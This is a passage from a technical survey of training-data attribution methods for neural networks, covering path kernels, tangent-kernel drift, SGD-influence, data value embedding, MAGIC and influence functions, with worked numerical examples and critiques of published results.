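f_T(x′) = f₀(x′) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x′, xᵢ)

aᵢ = −∫ eₜ(zᵢ) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt

The coefficient aᵢ is minus the average output error on zᵢ over the run, weighted by the kernel. In the two-parameter run, P is 4.6 and the output rises by 0.98, so the coefficient is 0.21. This is well below the initial error of 0.99 because the kernel was large mainly when little error remained. Only the product of P and the coefficient measures the example's contribution. If training continued, P would grow without limit and the coefficient would shrink toward zero, while their product would approach 0.99.

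To get from outputs to losses, we multiply the rate of change of the query's output by the query's own error. Integrating over the run gives

ℓ(θ₀, z′) − ℓ(θ_T, z′) = Σᵢ ∫ eₜ(z′) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) eₜ(zᵢ) dt

First-order TracIn is the discrete version of this formula, with a sum over visits in place of the integral and the learning rate in place of dt. For SGD, Domingos multiplies each example's term by an indicator that is 1 when the example is in the current minibatch and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to TracIn's sum over visits. The credits add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss in continuous time, but only approximately in first-order TracIn.

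### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine, an older kind of model, predicts by comparing the query x′ with stored training examples xᵢ. Its output is Σᵢ aᵢ K(x′, xᵢ) + b, sometimes followed by a nonlinear function. Domingos concludes from the theorem that every network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, and that the network's weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples.

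An ordinary kernel machine, however, uses the same coefficients and the same b for every query. In the theorem, aᵢ changes with the query x′ because it is an average weighted by Kₜ(x′, xᵢ), and the initial output f₀(x′), which replaces b, also changes with x′. Domingos acknowledges both differences in the first remark after the proof, but maintains that the coefficients play a similar role to the usual ones because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during learning get more weight.

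If the coefficients may depend on the query x′, we can write any function h in this form. For any kernel with positive values, setting aᵢ = (h(x′) − b) / (m K(x′, xᵢ)) makes the sum give h(x′) exactly. The form alone therefore places no restriction on the network, but the theorem does specify how the coefficients arise from the errors during training.

Dividing by P is also a problem because P can be zero. In the model with two features, the kernel between the two inputs is negative early in training and positive later, so at some moment its integral is zero. If training stopped then, the coefficient would be undefined, even though the example's contribution to the output is finite.

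Domingos also offers a version without this division. It includes the output error in the kernel, which makes every coefficient −1. A kernel has to be symmetric, but the error belongs to only one of the two inputs, so swapping them changes the value. Bell, Geyer and colleagues raise this objection to a closely related proposal in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023).

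I am also not convinced by Domingos's broader argument that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data. His reason is that networks compare inputs by the gradients of a function someone defined in advance. But the path kernel depends on the trajectory, which depends on the training data, so nobody can write it down before training, and it may contain a great deal that the network learned.

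None of this matters much for attribution. Coefficients that apply only to one query are acceptable when the aim is to explain that query. Attribution requires only the integral before the division by P.

### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and Bell and colleagues found a formula that is exact for them. Between θₛ and θₛ₊₁ the parameters jump in a straight line. The training gradients at θₛ determine the direction and length of this line, so those gradients should stay fixed for the whole step. The query's output gradient, on the other hand, does change along the line. Bell and colleagues therefore integrate it between the two parameter values:

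f(x′; θₛ₊₁) − f(x′; θₛ) = −η Σᵢ e(zᵢ) [∫₀¹ ∇f(x′; θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) du] · ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)

Here u runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, and e(zᵢ) is the error at θₛ. The two sides are equal for a step of any length, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

For example, the two-parameter model might start a training step at a = b = 0.1, with x = y = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The error is −0.99, so both parameters rise by 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0495, and the output rises from 0.01 to 0.02235. The kernel at the start is 0.02, which gives a predicted rise of 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0099, but the true rise is 0.01235. Each entry of the query's gradient starts at 0.1 and averages 0.12475 over the step. The dot product of this average gradient with the training gradient (0.1, 0.1) is 0.02495, and 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.02495 gives the true rise. Because the kernel grows during the step, the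 first-order formula underestimates the drop in loss here, whereas it overestimated the drop in the one-parameter model.

The same integration works for the loss if we use the query's loss gradient, as Lan and colleagues do when they divide the loss change among parameters. It also divides a minibatch's effect among its examples, since the step is a sum of their gradients. For the batch of A and B in the one-parameter model, each example gets 0.1875, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods agree here because the loss is quadratic, but they can differ for other losses.

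Bell and colleagues wanted the exact sum to also be a real kernel machine. The coefficients at each step, −η e(zᵢ), are the same for every query, but the product in the formula isn't symmetric because it treats the training input and the query differently. They make it symmetric by labelling every input as training or test data and using the fixed or the integrated gradient accordingly. They also initialize the last layer's weights to zero so that the initial output is the same for all queries. The result is one kernel machine for each training step.

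Merging these into a single kernel machine requires output errors that stay constant during training. For classifiers, Bell and colleagues keep them constant by treating the last operation, which turns the outputs into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy is then minus the output for the correct label, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. But as the network fits an example better, the gradient of that log-probability shrinks, so the change that used to be in the coefficient is now in the kernel. By their own account, there is no single kernel if this operation is part of the loss instead, and the argument doesn't cover squared error either.

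Bell and colleagues first drew points from three overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions and trained a network with one hidden layer to classify them. With 100 integration points per step, the exact path kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, saved its parameters after every step, and compared 1, 10 and 200 integration points. With a single point, which is equivalent to using the ordinary tangent kernel at the start of each step, the predictions differed visibly from the network's, so they needed to approximate the integral carefully to get an accurate match.

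This is a reason for caution about first-order TracIn, which uses the same starting kernels. Garima and colleagues checked their approximation on single steps, but small errors in the same direction can accumulate over a run. The exact method is impractical for large models, though, because it needs the parameters and every training example's gradient at every step, plus up to 200 gradients per step for each query.

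In the cluster experiment, the kernel's values also didn't follow the ordinary distance between points, and in most directions they were higher farther from the training data. Domingos had suggested that networks become unreliable far from their training examples because that is how kernel methods behave. In common kernel methods, similarity fades with distance. It did not fade here, so his explanation at least needs more work, although three clusters of artificial points are weak evidence about networks in general.

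### How much real kernels change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the tangent kernel changes during training in image classifiers such as ResNet20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They put the kernel values for all pairs of inputs in a table and compared tables from different times. Their kernel distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. It is 0 if one table is a multiple of the other.

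The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing at a lower, roughly constant speed. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern when they held the learning rate fixed, so lower learning rates late in training don't explain the slowdown.

To test which kernels are good enough to complete training, they also trained a network normally up to a certain epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training with the kernel frozen. When they froze the kernel after three or four epochs, the final error was at most a third of what it was when they froze it at the start. When they waited until epoch 30 to 90 of 200, the result matched that of ordinary training. The kernel doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the linear approximation also starts with everything the network has already learned.

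Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) removed that advantage in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They took kernels from different moments of a run, discarded the network's outputs, and fitted each kernel from scratch to 64,000 computer-generated training images, to distinguish dogs from horses. The kernel's test error was nearly constant for about the first 140 batches of the run, or half an epoch. It then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot of error against training time. It was still falling when they stopped after 32 epochs, with no sign of a transition to a slower phase.

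The disagreement is smaller than it looks, and Vyas and colleagues say their results are compatible with the earlier experiments. A straight line on such a graph means that every doubling of the training time reduces the error by the same percentage. The improvement per epoch therefore shrinks over time, which looks like an early burst on an ordinary graph. The two groups also measured different things, and a kernel can change a lot without performing better on the task. Neither result justifies treating the kernel as constant after the first few epochs.

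When Vyas and colleagues fitted the after-kernel to the same data that had trained the network, it was nearly as accurate as the network. But as the amount of training data grew, its test error fell more slowly than the network's. The network's error was proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.307. The exponent was −0.185 for the kernel at the start of training and −0.097 for an after-kernel from a run on 64,000 examples. That after-kernel had a lower error than one from a run on 16,000 examples, so the after-kernel was still improving with the amount of data used to train the network.

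The kernel does not change equally for all examples. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by difficulty, measured as the length of the output error vector averaged over ten training runs. For groups of 100 images with similar scores, they then computed how far the kernel among them changed in one epoch. The kernel changed faster for harder images. When they gave 10% of the images random labels, the speed dropped sharply for the very hardest ones. Paul and colleagues suspect that the network stops adapting to these images because they are mislabelled or unlike any others.

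They also conclude that the hard examples drive the changes in the kernel, but the measurement only shows for which images the kernel changes. Steps on any training image can cause that change. The finding is still a problem for methods with a frozen kernel, since hard examples are often the ones developers want to investigate.

All of these cosine distances ignore changes in the kernel's size. In the model f(x) = abx, the distance between the first kernel and the last is zero, even though late visits count a hundred times as much as they would with a frozen kernel. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) measures size by the trace of the kernel, which is the sum of K(x, x) over a set of inputs and thus the total squared length of the output gradients. In small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the trace kept rising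 until test loss reached its minimum.

The trace rose less, relative to its initial value, in wider networks. This relative growth scaled as the width to the power of about −0.8 for three-layer networks and −0.7 for four-layer networks, so doubling the width cut it by roughly 40%. The decline began at a width of around 500 on the two easier datasets and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that language models have much wider layers (14,336 units in Mistral-7B) and may therefore show some frozen-kernel behaviour. This is speculative, since they worked with small datasets and simple architectures and expect the results to change with more data and harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence with a frozen kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller.

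Depth and the spread of the initial weights also affect how much the kernel changes during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, varied both in fully connected networks. With large initial weights, the gradients grow from layer to layer, and the kernel changed substantially during training, more so in deeper networks. With small initial weights, the gradients shrink from layer to layer, and the kernel stayed nearly constant at any depth, but deep networks of this kind quickly become impossible to train. A network with a very stable kernel may therefore be unable to learn much.

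A wide network is also not guaranteed to match its frozen kernel in a real run. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on simulated data. The typical prediction error was about 0.2, compared with 0.06 for frozen-kernel regression with the formulas that include biases. They generated the data from one of these kernels, which explains why the kernels did so well but not why the networks did worse, since a network equivalent to its kernel would have done equally well. But they didn't measure how the kernel changed, and the networks may have needed more training, so the result is only weak evidence about kernel change.

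### When one kernel can stand in for the path

A single kernel is exact if the model is linear in its parameters. It is a good approximation if the network is very wide compared with its depth and the size of its training set, the initialisation is suitable, and the learning rate is small. Few networks used in practice clearly meet these conditions.

For ordinary networks, whether one fixed kernel is enough depends on its use. The after-kernel can reproduce the trained network's accuracy on its training data, so it is a reasonable basis for methods that explain the final model without using its training history. It cannot show how much an example contributed at each visit, because it contains neither the earlier kernels nor the earlier errors. Even if the kernel only grows in scale during training, freezing it gives early and late visits the wrong relative weight.

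Using a single kernel is much easier to justify over a short stretch of training. Fort and colleagues found that after the first few epochs, a linear approximation described further training well if the learning rate was very low. TracInCP relies on a similar approximation when it uses each checkpoint to represent the steps around it. Users can test this approximation by computing the kernel at neighbouring checkpoints for a sample of examples, including some difficult ones. The test needs both the cosine and the trace, since either can change while the other stays the same. If either changes a lot, the checkpoints are too far apart.

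## Removing an example from one training step

TracIn estimates how much a visit lowered the query's loss when it happened. Anyone deciding whether to delete an example usually needs to know how much higher the final loss would be without the visit. These two quantities can differ greatly because all the later training steps can change the visit's effect.

When each training step uses one example, a step's term in idealised TracIn also measures the effect of removing that example, immediately after the step. Skipping step s leaves the parameters at θₛ and the query's loss at ℓ(θₛ, z′), while taking it changes the loss to ℓ(θₛ₊₁, z′). The term is exactly the difference between these two losses.

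Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) measures it at the end of the run. As *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) defines it,

TSLOO = ℓ(θ′_T, z′) − ℓ(θ_T, z′)

where θ′_T is the result of leaving z out of step s and then replaying all later steps with the same minibatches and learning rates. For the last step of a run, TSLOO and idealised TracIn are equal.

The idea goes back to *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, in which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) remove an example from every step that used it. If the example was in a minibatch of b examples, they still divide the sum of the remaining gradients by b, so the other examples keep their weight. Ordinary leave-one-out retraining keeps less fixed, since it may shuffle the data differently or start from different random parameters.

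### The worked example again

In the one-parameter model, the steps on A and B moved w from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, where the query's loss was 0.03125. Without A, the step on B starts from 0 and ends at 0.5. Without B, the run stops at 0.5 after the step on A. Either way the final loss is 0.125, which is 0.09375 higher than with both steps. If we remove both, w stays at 0 and the loss is 0.5, an increase of 0.46875.

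| | A | B | Sum of the two | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised TracIn | 0.375 | 0.09375 | 0.46875 | – |
| TSLOO | 0.09375 | 0.09375 | 0.1875 | 0.46875 |

The traced credits of A and B differ by a factor of four, but removing either one has the same effect. The step on A lowered the loss a lot, but without it, the step on B would have produced most of that reduction.

The tie depends on the two steps being adjacent. Suppose the run visits a third example, C, between them, with the same input but the label 0. Then w goes from 0 to 0.5, back to 0.25 and then to 0.625. A has more traced credit than B (0.375 against 0.211) but a smaller removal effect (0.055 against 0.211). This is because the step on C undoes half of A's change to w, and the step on B then closes half of the remaining gap to 1.

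### Duplicates

The effects of removing each example separately do not add up to the total fall in loss. With ten copies of A in ten steps, removing any one of them raises the final loss by about 0.0000014, while removing all ten raises it by almost 0.5. An example with important content can therefore have a low TSLOO score if the run contained other examples with the same content.

Duplicates can also reinforce each other. If we train the two-parameter model f(x) = abx on A and then B, starting at a = b = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.5, the loss falls by 0.012 in the first step and 0.026 in the second. Removing either example raises the final loss by 0.026, so the two removal effects total 0.052, more than the total fall of 0.038. The step on A enlarged the tangent kernel, which made the step on B more effective. TracIn attributes the extra reduction to B, while TSLOO counts it for both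 examples because neither could have produced it alone.

Traced credits are better for explaining how a run reached its final loss, because they describe what happened and add up to the right total. TSLOO is better for questions about changing one visit. A decision about whether to delete a group of examples, such as all copies of a text, should rest on an estimate of the effect of removing the whole group. Removal effects are also not an obvious basis for paying the owners of duplicate texts, since they may give each copy almost no credit.

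### Following a removal through the later steps

An exact TSLOO score requires replaying the rest of the run for each visit, which is far too slow for a large training set. Hara and colleagues therefore estimate it by unrolling. Let δₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ be the gap between the parameters of the two runs. Right after the altered step, the gap is the part of the update that z would have contributed:

δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

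From then on, both runs train on the same minibatches, but at slightly different parameters. Let Hₜ be the Hessian of the minibatch's average loss at θₜ. To first order, the gradients of the two runs differ by Hₜδₜ, so

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this up to the end and taking the dot product with the query's final gradient gives the SGD-influence:

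(ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(θ_T, z′) · [(I − ηₜHₜ) multiplied over t = T−1, …, s+1] ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

Hara and colleagues use the name for the true difference in the parameters and call the formula its estimator. If an example is used in several steps, they add up the terms for those steps. Near a minimum, adding these terms over a long run leads to the inverse Hessian in static influence functions.

In a direction with curvature h, each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. The gap grows when the curvature is negative, but it shrinks when the curvature is positive and the learning rate η is small, so later training gradually erases the effect of the visit.

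For A in the one-parameter model, the gradient at the visit is −1, the single later step multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the query's final gradient is −0.25. The SGD-influence is 0.5 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.0625. B has no later steps, so its score is 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The formula correctly gives A and B equal scores but underestimates the true effect of 0.09375. The estimated gap in w, −0.25, is exact for both examples. The error comes entirely from multiplying by the query's final gradient, which treats the query's loss as a straight line between w = 0.75 and w = 0.5.

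In the two-parameter run, the curvature during the step on B is negative along the direction in which a and b move, so the gap left by removing A grows by a factor of 1.47.

To compute the scores, Hara and colleagues store the parameters, the learning rate and the members of the minibatch at every training step. After training, they start with the query's final gradient and go back through the run. At each step, they take the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each example in the minibatch, then multiply the vector by I − ηₜHₜ. This multiplication doesn't require building the Hessian, so one pass back through the run scores every training example for one query. TracIn has almost the same form, but it uses the query's gradient at the step when the model trained on the example, while SGD-influence uses the final gradient carried back through the later steps.

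### How accurate SGD-influence is

Hara and colleagues prove two bounds on the error in the estimated parameter gap. The first applies when the loss's curvature always lies between two positive numbers, λ and Λ, and the learning rate ηₜ at each step t is at most 1/Λ. Let h(a) be the length the initial gap would have if every later step multiplied it by 1 − ηₜa. Then the error is at most √(2h(λ)² + 2h(Λ)²).

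This bound is weaker than it looks. Hara and colleagues also prove that the true gap is no longer than h(λ), which is smaller than the bound, so an estimator that always returned zero would have a better guarantee. The theorem does show that the error vanishes as training continues, but the effect being estimated vanishes too.

The second bound allows losses of any shape, provided that the gradients and curvature are bounded and the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the bound is proportional to LT times an exponential in √T. If L is zero, the estimated gap is exact, as in the one-parameter model. For a neural network trained for many thousands of steps, the exponential makes the bound too large to be useful, though the actual error may be far smaller.

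In their experiments, Hara and colleagues trained on sets of only 200 examples so that they could rerun SGD without each one. The data were income records (Adult), newsgroup posts about two kinds of computer, and MNIST images of 1s and 7s. They compared the true and estimated rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages over 100 random samples of the data.

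| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, static influence function | Neural network, SGD-influence | Neural network, static influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Hara and colleagues describe the estimates as accurate. That is fair for logistic regression, where the loss is convex, but too strong for the networks. A tau of 0.45 means that the estimates put about 72% of all pairs of examples in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. These networks had two layers of eight units and trained for about 100 steps, so they should have been an easy case. The estimates were also compared with the true parameter gap multiplied by the query's final gradient, not with the real change in loss. In the one-parameter model, the estimates would have passed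 this test perfectly despite being a third too low.

The researchers then used the scores to clean larger datasets. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and removed the images whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on 10,000 validation images. Removing 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST, or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10, lowered test error by a statistically significant amount. Choosing images with static influence functions helped less, and removing visual outliers, such as images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, did not help significantly. Going back through only the last epoch worked about as well as the full method.

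In the main version of this test, however, the removed images were used in the first 19 epochs and left out only of the last. This is a fair test of removing late visits, but removing the images so late may explain part of the shortcut's success.

### Data value embedding

Hara's backward pass starts from the query, so every new query needs another pass. Several of the researchers behind In-Run Data Shapley found a way around this. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, separate the part of the SGD-influence formula that doesn't involve the query:

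E(z, s) = ηₛ [(I − ηₜHₜ) multiplied over t = T−1, …, s+1] ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

This vector is called the data value embedding of z at step s, and it is the estimated parameter gap at the end of the run. Here the learning rate includes the factor 1/b, and Hₜ is the sum over the minibatch. Once the embedding is stored, scoring a new query takes one dot product with the query's final gradient.

The Hessians are still too expensive for a large model. Wang and colleagues replace each one with a sum over the minibatch, in which every example contributes the outer product of its loss gradient with itself, meaning the matrix of all products of two of the gradient's entries. They call this the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. The embedding then satisfies a recursion:

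E(z, s) = ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) − ηₛ Σ [∇ℓ(θₜ, zⱼ) · ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)] E(zⱼ, t), summed over all later steps t and the examples zⱼ in their minibatches

An example in the last step has no later examples to subtract, so its embedding is its gradient times the learning rate. The computation starts with the last step and works backward. A running matrix collects the contributions of later examples, which avoids comparing every pair.

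The dot product in brackets is the one TracIn uses, except that its two gradients come from different training steps. It is large when a later example is similar to z, as measured by the network's gradients, and the recursion then subtracts a large part of that example's embedding. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which has little effect on the final model if many similar texts follow, because they teach much the same material. The early text keeps more of its effect if few others cover the subject.

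This is plausible later in training, but the approximation makes it look more general than it is. A sum of outer products never has negative curvature, so it can't represent duplicates that reinforce each other. In the two-parameter run, the gap left by A grows by a factor of 1.47 during the step on B, but the approximation gives a factor of 0.98.

The approximation can also underestimate positive curvature. For a squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix contains only output gradients, but the outer product of loss gradients also contains the squared output error, so it shrinks as the network fits the data. In the one-parameter model, the outer product gives a curvature of 0.25 instead of 1 during the step on B. A's score becomes 0.109 while B's stays at 0.0625, so the two scores are no longer equal. With cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues mainly have in mind, the two matrices agree on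 average if the labels are distributed according to the network's predicted probabilities. The outer product is therefore better justified for cross-entropy, but it is still an approximation.

One test of the method trained a small network on MNIST for three epochs and compared the scores with the effects of actual retraining, keeping everything else the same. It removed examples either from the last epoch only or from all three. For removal from all three, the embeddings from the three visits were added up. The scores correlated strongly with the true effects in both cases, while scores from static influence functions correlated very weakly. An influence function gives an example the same score no matter how many of its visits are removed. Removal from the last epoch is the easiest case for unrolling because few steps follow.

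For large models, Wang and colleagues compress the stored gradients with random projection and the two-vector shortcut from In-Run Data Shapley. They also treat the layers as independent. They measured the costs on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile:

| | Data value embedding | LoGRA (efficient influence functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 171 GB | 170 GB |
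| Peak GPU memory | 64.6 GB while saving gradients, 0.84 GB afterwards | 63.6 GB |
| Training examples processed per second | 667.5 | 41.6 |

The method is 16 times faster here because it reuses gradients that training has already computed, while LoGRA has to compute the gradient of every training example on the final model. Users must therefore decide before the run begins to save those gradients. The formula also assumes plain SGD, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for Adam. A later method, AdamW-influence, adapts the unrolling to a variant of Adam.

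Removing another training text can matter more than removing an exact copy of the query. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model was GPT-2 and the query was identical to a training text about a military video game. The video game text had the highest score after the second and third epochs. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war had the highest score, because the model had trained on the video game text during the second of the three phases of influence that Wang and colleagues describe, when scores are low.

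### Differentiating the whole run

Unrolling differentiates through the training process, so automatic differentiation software can do it without a simplified Hessian. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 removes the example. If the initial parameters and the data order are fixed, the query's final loss is a function of these weights. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of this function with respect to each weight, and predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives.

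The computation goes backward through the run, as Hara's does, but the vector it carries back also covers the optimiser's internal state, such as Adam's running averages. The REPLAY algorithm makes this feasible by recomputing earlier states from a small number of saved ones. For a run of T steps, it needs about T + T log T training steps and keeps about log T states in memory.

For plain SGD, MAGIC's derivative equals the SGD-influence summed over an example's visits. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example is an approximation. In the one-parameter model, it gives A and B 0.0625 each, so the predicted increase in loss from removing both is 0.125, while the actual increase is 0.46875.

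MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a small part of a real network's training data very accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data, retrained, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the other methods' scores had to be rescaled. Its accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as one would expect of a straight-line approximation.

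The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC, which predicts the result of one particular run, because retraining used the same random choices as that run. The older methods are designed to predict the average result over many random runs.

Two differences may explain why these results look so much better than Hara's, even though the formula is the same for SGD. First, Ilyas and Engstrom tested it differently, removing many examples at once and comparing losses directly. Second, they require smooth training, in which a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. They warn that many standard training procedures are not smooth. One can often find a smooth variant, but it may take work. A simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what follows, although this leaves out the earliest examples.

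The other obstacle is the amount of computation. One query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 100 queries would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper's two algorithms choose a small number of these combinations and reconstruct approximate scores for each query. MAGE is designed to minimise the total error in the scores, which favours queries with large scores, while SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS on every query. With these algorithms, each backward pass needs an additional forward pass.

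Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC independently and found a limit on the length of run it can handle. They trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the vector carried backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the vector's size stopped the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs, close to chance.

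Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps, and attributed only those steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four such windows. The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same removals, though this baseline is cruder than TracIn with a term for every visit. Lengthening a window of the smaller model to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08. The longer windows also had smaller minibatches, so window length may not be the only cause.

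They also found a realistic version of the problem with A and B. MAGIC gave both strongly helpful and strongly harmful scores to training texts that showed arithmetic worked out step by step, and these scores averaged close to zero. But when they deleted all such texts from eight epochs of further training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. This may be partly because the texts had the same format as the test.

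### When the learner collects its own data

All these methods assume that a removal leaves the later minibatches unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines what data it collects. Removing one visit changes the policy, which changes the later data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define the removal effect. Replay trains the altered learner on the recorded later data, as TSLOO does. Intervention keeps only what happened up to the removed visit and lets the altered learner collect new data. Rege proves that the two definitions give the same effect if the later data don't depend on the learner.

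The difference shows up in as few as two rounds. Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines, where the first always pays 1 and the second pays nothing. It starts with a 50% probability of choosing the first. Under the learning rule from one of Rege's examples, whenever the chosen machine pays, its log-odds increase by η divided by the probability of choosing it. With η = 0.5, a win on the first machine in round 1 raises the probability of choosing it from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second win would raise it to 0.84.

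If we remove the update after the first win and replay the second round as it was, the final probability of choosing the better machine is 0.14 lower, averaged over what could have happened in that round. Under intervention, the altered learner is also less likely to choose the better machine in the second round, so it has less chance to learn from a win. The final probability is then 0.20 lower, so replay misses over a quarter of the effect.

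Rege shows that the interventional effect always equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the changed data. In one of Rege's examples, the interventional effect and the average replay effect have opposite signs. Rege also shows that the correction can't in general be worked out from replays, however many one has. But it can be worked out by reweighting the recorded data if the learner affects the data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the recorded data cover the actions the altered learner might take.

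*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends unrolling to this case. It studies PPO, a widely used algorithm that, in each round, collects a batch of data with the current policy and takes several gradient steps on it. The recursion has two terms. The first is the usual one, which multiplies the parameter gap by I − ηₜHₜ at each step. The second accounts for sampling. It uses the gap at the start of the round to estimate how much more or less likely the altered policy would have been to collect each recorded example, and multiplies this estimate by the example's loss gradient.

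They also prove a bound on the size of the sampling term. When the learning rate is small compared with the curvature and falls from round to round, the ratio of this bound to the main effect grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so they suggest leaving the term out.

The sampling term made no visible difference in Liu and colleagues' test on two simulated robots. The LDS was 0.191 and 0.218 without the term and 0.192 and 0.218 with it, while TracIn scored 0.055 and 0.138. However, the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered policy could collect different data only once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling effect could dominate in other settings. The scores were also low, so most of the variation in the retrained policies remained unexplained.

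Immediate and final effects can be opposite here too. In a spacecraft-landing game, Liu and colleagues found that some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful when measured within a single round, but removing them made the policy worse in the long run.

Liu and colleagues used the scores without the sampling term to filter training data. Their method, RINSE, trains for up to five rounds, removes the data with the most harmful scores, goes back to the start of the window and retrains on what is left. Across six control tasks and games, it needed 42.8% less collected data on average to match standard PPO. Retraining made it take 3% and 16% longer than standard PPO on two of the six. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard training.

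These results support using the scores as a filter, but they provide little evidence about whether the sampling effect can be ignored. RINSE retrains on the recorded data, so the replay effect is the relevant one within each window.

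## Static influence functions and how they relate to tracing

Unrolling follows the effect of removing an example through every later update, so it needs a record of the training run, whereas a static influence function needs only the finished model and the training data. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 80s to measure how much a fitted model depends on single observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

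### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise it. Now give the example z a little extra weight ε, so that the function to minimise becomes R(θ) + ε ℓ(θ, z). The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ̂ + Δ, z) = 0

Both ε and Δ are small, so we expand to first order and drop their product. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. With H for the Hessian of R at θ̂, this leaves

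HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(θ̂, z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, which shifts the parameters by (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z). The dot product with the query's gradient gives the predicted rise in the query's loss:

static influence of z on z′ = (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ̂, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

(Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight, so their sign is the opposite.)

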